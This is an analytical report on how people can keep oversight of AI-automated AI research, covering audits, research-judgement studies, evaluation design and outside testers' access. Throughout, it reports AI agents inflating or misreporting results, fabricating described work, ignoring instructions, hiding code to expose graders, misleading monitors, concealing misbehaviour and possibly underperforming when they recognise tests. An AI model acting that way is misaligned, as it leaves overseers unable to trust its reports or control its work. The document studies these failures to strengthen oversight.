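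A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must stop work on the contribution and pause all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on it until the team can show that it understands the work. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. If a department fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The company may not punish individuals for failing, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

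The auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits can therefore show that a company has broadly lost track of its own work, but they would probably miss a single dangerous contribution. The auditors could improve their chances by also targeting suspicious cases, such as large changes that attracted little human review.

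No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, without binding consequences. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. That is a small amount of time for a frontier company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise covers testing what the staff understand.

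Research could pass an audit and still be unsafe. People can understand their work thoroughly but be wrong about its risks, and the proposal deliberately doesn't fail anyone for poor scientific judgement. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access would also have a reason to pass weak teams. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues suggest making audits mandatory and not letting the company choose its auditor.

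Even so, unlike ordinary code review, the proposal would let someone outside the company check whether the people approving the agents' work still understand it, and it would require a stop if they didn't. Besides taking auditors' time, this would limit how much research a company could hand to its agents. If understanding an agent-workday took two hours, one person could direct at most four in an eight-hour day and still understand them all. The audits cover only the important aspects of the work, so the real limit would be higher, but competing companies would still have a strong reason to lower the standard unless the law held all of them to it.

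## Choosing research directions and judging results

Even a team that understands everything its agents did may have given them the wrong problem. Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to choose promising questions, spot dead ends and tell which results to trust. People still make most of these judgements at the leading companies. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of four frontier companies, which saw no sign that any company was leaving its research priorities or its budget to agents.

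That doesn't prove agents would do it badly. Judgement covers several abilities, and researchers have tested five of them more or less separately: proposing ideas, predicting which will work, choosing the next step, inventing a method, and deciding whether a finished result is sound.

### Proposing ideas

Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small follow-up experiments. The models proposed 415. Other AI agents tried to run them all, and AI judges assessed the results. The judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. About 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction.

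The models were worse at ranking their ideas than at coming up with them. Each proposed five experiments at a time, and its top choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment it had listed first would have worked about as well. No people took part, so we don't know whether researchers would have chosen better.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, did compare models with people. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely these matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models' ideas reached only 18% of the human level. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave their worst ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that the low score isn't a sign of originality, even though the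 measure counts any idea that nobody published as a miss. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a field is working on but struggle to turn them into concrete approaches.

### Predicting which idea will work

A researcher who can tell in advance which idea will fail saves the compute needed to test it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in language models, using pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The models had to pick which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, about as good as guessing. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones.

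Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers, five for each topic, and took the majority view. The researchers were right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%), a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers did about as well as a coin toss, even in their own fields. But they spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than they would before committing months of work.

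*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' opinions as the right answers and found the opposite ranking. A model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

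The test favours people in one respect, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that researchers were confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points. Before the discussions and this filtering, researchers agreed on an estimated 53% of comparisons. The models' scores have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

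Nobody has carried out the proposals in the 92 pairs. Where a model disagreed with the researchers, it might have been right.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude models on single decisions, using its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Claude Opus 4.5's choice was judged better 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64%.

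Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone wrong. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share $q$ of all decisions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the best model would win about

$$0.64\,q+0.20\,(1-q)$$

of the time, which is more than half only if $q$ is above 68%. The Claude that judged the suggestions also had to guess how they would have turned out, since nobody tried them.

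Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a whole series of decisions and did try them. They wrote eight research problems, such as choosing pre-training data, each with an automatic score. The model designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out on a single chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt set the standard. The main measure is

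$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{chip time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{chip time the model needs to reach it}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half the expert's chip time. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' multiplier, which reflects how quickly they find good solutions, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

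### Inventing a method

A person may do well at all of this by combining existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the AI submissions, and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, for components missing from the published literature. It found none in these or in the human experts' submissions, so this result doesn't show a human advantage. A budget of 40 hours on one chip may be too small to invent something new.

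*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test by Epoch AI called InnovationEval. Epoch AI chose SDPO, a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent something as good. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over an already strong method, or 35% ignoring how much its technique slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

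Both models made their results look better than they were. Training depends partly on luck, so repeating nearly the same run and reporting the best one can make a useless change look helpful. The models' notes show that they knew this. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left its repeats out. Two newer models, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, did better but still didn't match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too.

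This is a single test, and it compares the models with a human success. Epoch AI picked SDPO because it worked, but many researchers who try to invent a training technique also fail.

By contrast, the agents beat the experts in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and flattery. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip and was scored on public benchmarks. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

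Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours to think but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. The team also tried a setting closer to frontier development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated behaviour test to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

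Anthropic reports an even larger gap in research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model learned only to match its weak supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

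### Deciding whether a result is sound

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions without giving it a score to optimize. The questions were the central ones from two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time to answer each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would any submission. On a six-point scale, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

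The agents did all the engineering. They began with ideas much like the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The researcher who graded this agent's paper called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents ignored explicit instructions and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

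AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of these problems. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. This suggests that models may recognise poor research more easily than they can fix it. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewer could tell good work from bad or would have rejected any paper. The original researchers also knew that they were grading an AI and had answered the question in their own way, which may have influenced their grading, although a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

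Kim, Geng and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on a larger scale in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied follow-up questions from their own work and listed conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 also failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this in their two cases, so the rate probably depends heavily on the agent and the task.

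### Why a score makes such a difference

A score lets an agent replace judgement with trial and error. Suppose each attempt has only a 2% chance of beating the best human method. The chance that at least one of 150 attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.98^{150}\approx 95\%$$

The agent doesn't need to know in advance which attempt will work, because it can pick the one with the best score. Without a score, it must judge the 150 results itself. InnovationEval shows that a score isn't always enough. If the starting method is already strong and known tricks add little, trying more of them won't help.

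Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a score more directly by hiding it on four of their problems. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores. Still, both models' performance roughly halved on the same problems, which fits the results of the other studies.

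Even when results are scored, someone has to decide whether a small improvement is real. The strongest human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

### A lasting limit or a lack of practice

One explanation is that good judgement needs something today's models can't gain from more training. Anthropic accepts that this is possible and says progress might then require a new kind of model. TASTE gives this view some support, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on other tests but were close to guessing when they judged proposals.

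The other explanation is that models have had little to practise on. The web is full of finished papers but has few records of the options researchers considered, what they expected and what happened. Models can improve a lot when they get this information. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on outcomes alone raised GPT-4.1 from 52% to 77%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, likewise found that small models trained on outcomes matched or beat frontier models.

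*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four universities, provides some evidence that such learning transfers. Models chose which experiments to run in several rounds of automated research. Lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the best improvement the models found by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

Lack of practice explains the evidence better than lack of ability, at least for experiments that take hours or days. It explains the poor results on TASTE, because getting better at coding doesn't teach a model which safety proposals succeed. It also explains the large gains from fairly small sets of outcomes, which would be surprising if models lacked the ability altogether. Anthropic similarly suggests that judgement may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire,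 like explaining jokes.

For the largest decisions, though, the lack of practice may last. The Amazon study drew on about 2,600 experiments, which used 171,000 chip-hours in total, or about 66 each. A full-size training run can use thousands of chips for weeks, so even a leading company completes few of them. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for outcomes when experts disagree as much as they did in TASTE. Experiments also can't settle some choices, such as whether Microsoft AI ought to have cared more about saving calculations or saving time.

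One way to test the two explanations would be to train a model on the outcomes of many small experiments and have it rank a company's large projects before they start. If it ranked them better than the company's senior researchers did, the case for a lasting limit would be weak.

### Whether people keep their judgement

People may get worse at judging research as agents take over the rest of the work. Wen and colleagues describe predicting outcomes as a skill that even experts gain only through long experience. Much of that experience consists of running experiments that fail. The best TasteVal experts checked for chance variation first, which is the kind of habit people form after mistaking a chance result for progress.

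The evidence that this is happening is weak. An Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That suggests some researchers are losing track of their work, but not that they now choose worse projects. The randomised experiments on programmers who learned with AI help tested how well they understood code, which is a different skill from choosing projects. Judgement could even improve, because someone whose agents run ten times as many experiments can learn from ten times as many results. But they would have to predict the results beforehand and look closely at the surprises, and busy people may do neither. New researchers are probably at greater risk than senior ones, who learned by doing the work themselves.

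A company could test this worry by having its researchers predict the outcome of each important experiment. The worry would be justified if their accuracy fell over the years, and fell least among those who still ran some experiments by hand.

### How much development depends on it

If nobody set directions, today's agents would keep improving their scores on whatever measures they already had. Chen and colleagues' agents did well without human ideas, but people had decided which kinds of bad behaviour to reduce and which benchmarks to use. People therefore still have to choose the goals of development, even where their ideas about methods are no longer needed.

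Judgement may also be becoming a bottleneck. Anthropic's staff now have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. The company estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and everything else took no time, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at 20 times, or at about 11 times if the share were 9%.

Anthropic argues that this wouldn't prevent rapid progress, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right for small experiments, where a company that can't tell which of two ideas is better can use more compute to try both. It can't do that with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so people's judgement is hardest to replace in a small number of very expensive decisions.

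### Recording decisions

Judgement is hard for outsiders to control. A few senior people in each company hold most of it, and outsiders can't measure it or take it away. A decision to pursue a new direction may go unrecorded apart from a sentence said in a meeting. Even the people who make such decisions often can't fully explain them, so an inspector has nothing to examine directly.

Yet the people who choose directions know what a company is trying to build before any model exists to test. Some of that knowledge could go into a record. For each large project, a company could write down:

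- what question the project should answer, and what it might enable a model to do;
- whether a person or an agent proposed it, and which alternatives they rejected;
- who approved it, when and on what grounds;
- what result the approver expected, how likely they thought it was, and what would make them stop;
- who accepted the final result, and what they checked.

The record should also include instructions to agents, even short ones. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote complete papers without research input from people, but the kind of research it did varied with the one or two sentences that set its research area.

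Chen and colleagues showed that agents can keep large numbers of such records. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. The system then locked the text so the agent couldn't change it after seeing the result. AI monitors compared the paper with the code and checked for rule-breaking. A later search still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in some of those 39 the agent had tried to mislead the monitors.

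Records of human decisions would be easier to fake. An approver could have a model write convincing grounds for a decision made for other reasons, or for no reason. Predictions are harder to fake because events later test them. An auditor could use the Brier score, which is the average of

$$(\text{stated probability}-\text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 if the expected result occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16. An approver who can't beat the project's general success rate may not be judging the proposals at all. The auditor would also have to look at what people chose to predict. In Kanke's study, some models set themselves easier targets than others, and reached them about twice as often.

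A record lets outsiders see a decision but gives them no power over it. Chen and colleagues' system also allowed for refusal, because its evaluator scored only approved methods, and changing the code cancelled the approval. A company could similarly program its computing clusters to reject any large job without a matching record and a named person's approval. That person could then stop a project before it used much compute, provided the company gave them time to read the proposal and didn't punish them for saying no.

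## Designing the tests that show what a model can do

People who can refuse a project or release need evidence of what the model can do. Much of that evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. For each one, someone has to choose a skill or threat, write tasks that reveal it, work out the correct answers, measure how well people do on them, score the model and decide what the score means. AI now does a lot of the writing and scoring, but people still do most of the rest.

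### Choosing what to measure

An evaluation usually starts with a question too vague to test, and somebody has to turn it into tasks. Examples in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) are whether AI can do AI research and whether it can improve at a task by repeating it. Epoch AI sees two main difficulties in testing AI research. The most important research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't observe it, and realistic experiments need a lot of expensive chips.

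Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) narrowed its evaluation to whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR then chose five tasks, including a contest in training a small language model and an assessment of a set of conceptual arguments. An AI system could have suggested these tasks, but no automatic score can settle which dangers deserve a test, because that depends on what people fear and how much risk they will accept.

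### Writing the tasks

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, shows how much work people put into a test. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the goal by trial and error. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games' designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program one. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and could not rely on language or culture.

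A program then played each game at random for up to a million moves, to find moves that crashed the game and to check that a player could almost never get past the introductory level by luck. The team's limit was one lucky win in 10,000 attempts.

Language models can write some kinds of test. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for automated auditing. A person writes a short instruction, for example to test whether a model will deceive its user to reach a goal. An AI auditor then invents a scenario and plays the user and the software tools over many turns, and another AI scores the conversation. Anthropic tried 111 such instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months after Petri, turns a description of one behaviour into a set of scenarios and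 measures how often the behaviour occurs.

These tools greatly reduce the work of writing and reading conversations, so one person can explore many more situations. That person still has to say what to look for and check whether the AI judge detects it.

Designing a good evaluation from scratch is harder for AI. METR asked models to do this for its November 2026 update, and its staff found none of the results useful. This may not last, because newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, according to Newsroom America. In METR's update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, as does assessing research proposals, where models did badly on TASTE.

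### Establishing the correct answers

Most automatic scoring needs an answer key, and the people who write it may know less than the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Experts would rather publish important new results than contribute them, so many adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers. One contributor took about a day to adapt a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four.

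Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and an AI judge might wrongly decide that two versions differ. To avoid this, the team supplied values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a numerical answer, which a program could compare with the answer key.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Its score was lower at first, but when the experts rechecked several answers that the team had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's answers were all right. An automated check also found that two questions had left out a necessary convention, so the team changed the answer key to accept the alternatives.

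Errors in a test's answer key can make the best model look worse than it is. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every question scores only 94%, and a gap of a few points between two strong models may not reflect a real difference in ability. Rechecking the questions where the model disagrees with the key fixes many of these errors, but it misses any that the model and the expert both made. It is also expensive to bring experts back for this. As models improve, the experts' job changes from writing the answers to working out who is right when the model disagrees.

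Some tests have no answer key. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 open problems in mathematics and physics, one dating from 1742. GLM-5.3, one of the seven models that took the test, graded all 574 submissions. Using a model as the judge is cheap, but it may accept a flawed argument because it would have made the same mistake. In mathematics, developers can avoid this problem by asking for a proof that a computer can check step by step. A computer can't check a company's safety policy or a plan for a biology experiment in this way.

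### Measuring how well people do

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on the same tasks as the AI. For its time horizons, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives unusually slow ones less weight than an ordinary average does. AI can't replace these people because METR is measuring human performance.

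The ARC Prize Foundation needed a broader sample, so it ran sessions three times a week in San Francisco, where ten members of the public tried each game. It kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't mean that a typical person could.

Baselines become expensive as tasks get longer. Suppose an evaluator wants two successful human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours:

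$$50\times 2\times 32 = 3{,}200\ \text{hours}$$

That is 80 weeks of full-time work for one expert, before counting anyone who gives up. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months and the evaluator wants tasks of matching length, the bill grows about tenfold a year:

$$2^{12/3.6}\approx 10$$

After a year, each task would take an expert about two months, by which time the developer might have released another model.

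Evaluators can save money by estimating how long a task takes humans instead of timing them, but this is less accurate. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has to guess the human time more often for its longest tasks than for shorter ones. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

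METR's averages also leave out the people who failed, which makes tasks look quicker than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two experts would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 16 hours could really be anywhere from 7 to 37. The doubling time is much more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A rule that took effect when a model reached a time horizon of, say, 20 hours would depend on the less reliable measurement.

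### Running the test and reading the score

Before running the main test on a model, METR's staff try the model on a small practice set, choose the software that will give it tools, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. The main test consists of about 1,000 runs, which could finish in a day but take at least one to two weeks because the equipment and the tasks often break.

The setup of a test can affect the score as much as the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one ARC-AGI-3 game without special software and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the software. A low score may therefore show only that nobody had yet found the right setup, and a high score may reflect the work of the people who built the setup.

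The scoring rule is another human choice. If a person finishes a level of ARC-AGI-3 in $h$ moves and the AI needs $a$, the basic score is

$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for levels where the AI does better than the person. An AI that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The squaring penalises blind trial and error. Someone who cared only about whether the AI finished could use the same runs and report a much higher score.

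Cheating makes the choice harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
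|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures reliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. AI helps find cheating by searching the records of each run, and then several people judge the flagged cases.

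Even an honest run of failures proves less than it seems to. A model that can do something dangerous once in ten attempts has about a 4% chance of failing 30 tests in a row:

$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$$

If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of independent attempts, a criminal who let it try 20 times would have about an 88% chance of at least one success. Someone has to decide how small the chance of success must be, and that determines how many tests the evaluator needs to run.

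A high score can also mislead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of how long a task models can complete with figures from companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimates are converted from scores on another index, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a gap this large means that success on clean tasks doesn't by itself show that a model can do a job.

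### How quickly tests wear out

The first ARC test appeared in 2019 and remained a useful measure until 2024, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. A harder version came out in March 2025, and models made rapid progress on it that year. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, when frontier models scored 0.5% or less. The foundation expects to need further versions as models improve.

METR has had the same trouble. It enlarged its set of tasks in January, but even the new version had relatively few that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities, because it didn't have enough hard tasks ready to use (METR, 2026). By November, Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of METR's update that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".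 METR had to estimate how long people would take to do the update's longest tasks, and the more open-ended ones are harder to score. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

When the available tests can't fully measure what a model can do, outsiders depend more on the developer. METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the trend, partly because its test results were consistent with this and partly because Anthropic supplied further evidence. The conclusion was reasonable, but METR could no longer have reached it by testing alone.

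Some tests also lose their value because developers have seen them. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that companies trained models, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its earlier tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of numbers, the model correctly named the colour that ARC puzzles assign to each number, although the question mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could have raised its score by ordering training data on those topics, without making its model much better at anything else.

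### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. This weakens evidence of good behaviour most. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Its measured rate would be

$$0.20\times 5\%=1\%$$

An evaluator who didn't know this would underestimate the problem by a factor of five.

Tests of ability suffer less when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Knowing this doesn't enable the model to solve a hard problem, so a success without cheating still shows what it can do. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might be holding back. METR had AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this, and concluded in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. This method works only as long as models include their real reasons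 in their written reasoning.

Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic tried to do in a second version of Petri in January 2026, but they also have to interpret improvements in a model's behavior with care. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also have caught something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators couldn't distinguish real improvement from concealment by testing the finished model. They would need access to the company's internal systems.

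A test before release also cannot establish a firm upper limit on the abilities of a model that keeps learning afterwards. Epoch AI has models play a long board game repeatedly to see whether they get better with practice, and so far they have shown little sign of improvement.

### Would development stop without new tests?

AI development still needs people to design tests, but outsiders couldn't slow it much by refusing to do this work. If people stopped designing tests, developers could keep improving their models' scores on existing ones. That progress would become less useful as models mastered those tests, because agents do much worse research when they can't see a score. But a developer can hire its own test writers, and the same skills produce tasks for training.

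Outside testing is short of people, but development continues without it. METR doesn't have time to measure every important model. In mid-2026, its list of time horizons had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, though all three were already public.

An outside test is easier to control than web text because its owner can keep it secret. Withholding the test would stop a developer from building or releasing a model only if a law or contract required the developer to get a result from it first.

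Such a test could work as an oversight point even if AI wrote most of the tasks, as long as the outside body chooses what to test, checks the tasks, keeps them secret and reports the result. Before receiving the model, the body could also fix the pass mark and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then prove that it hadn't made the test easier or harder after seeing the results.

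This needs several things that are hard to get together:

- **Access before release.** The evaluator needs the model early enough to affect the decision, including a version without the filters that might hide a dangerous skill.
- **Independence.** The developer shouldn't be able to choose the evaluator, edit its findings or punish it for an unwelcome one.
- **Secrecy.** Running a test through a developer's online service gives the developer a chance to see the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the 55 games it uses this way as only "semi-private" and keeps another 55 more closely guarded.
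- **Time.** People must be able to find a good setup, investigate cheating and settle disputed answers.
- **Authority.** Someone must be entitled to delay or refuse the release if the model fails.

Using AI to write the tasks makes it cheaper to replace questions that a developer has seen, but an evaluator that used the developer's own model could reveal the new questions to the developer. It would be safer for the evaluator to run an open-weight model on its own computers and have people check a sample of the tasks for faults. Keeping the questions secret also means fewer people can spot mistakes in the answer key, so developers would need a way to appeal to an independent expert who is allowed to see the question.

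### What outside evaluators get now

METR's evaluations in 2026 met only some of these conditions. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and added a few tests of its own.

| Model | What the company provided | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model and a "railfree" version, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it |
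| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of access with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days of access for testing | Anthropic could review and edit it |

METR needs about ten business days for one time-horizon evaluation when things go well. A window of that length leaves little time to write new tasks for a model that is better than expected, and no time to measure how people do on them.

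This access still gave METR more than the public could get. The raw reasoning helps evaluators notice cheating, and the questionnaires cover matters that no test of the model could reveal. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its misbehaviour.

The companies' power over the reports is harder to assess. METR says it understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's later agreement with Anthropic, for an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, let METR disclose whether redactions had affected its findings.

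METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes one reason to please the companies. But it accepts free use of their models, and it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Twelve of the 15 model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone could download. METR could test those without permission, but only once it was too late to prevent their release.

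Government testers have a similar problem when access is voluntary, as it is for much of AISI's work. A developer that expects a bad result can offer less time or a less capable version, or decline the test. An evaluator can publish its doubts if its agreement allows, and the developer may listen. But METR cannot delay a model, and neither secret tests nor longer access would change that.

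## Making chips and running data centres

Unlike an outside evaluator, a government can delay a model by refusing to let its developer buy the chips to train it. Since 2022 the United States has required export licences for the most powerful AI chips and has denied them by default for China, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). This policy has lasted long enough to show the effects of withholding an input. It works through a supply chain in which one to three companies dominate each of several steps.

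### From a design to a working chip

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, simulate them and turn the code into a layout, mostly with software from three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens). Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others.

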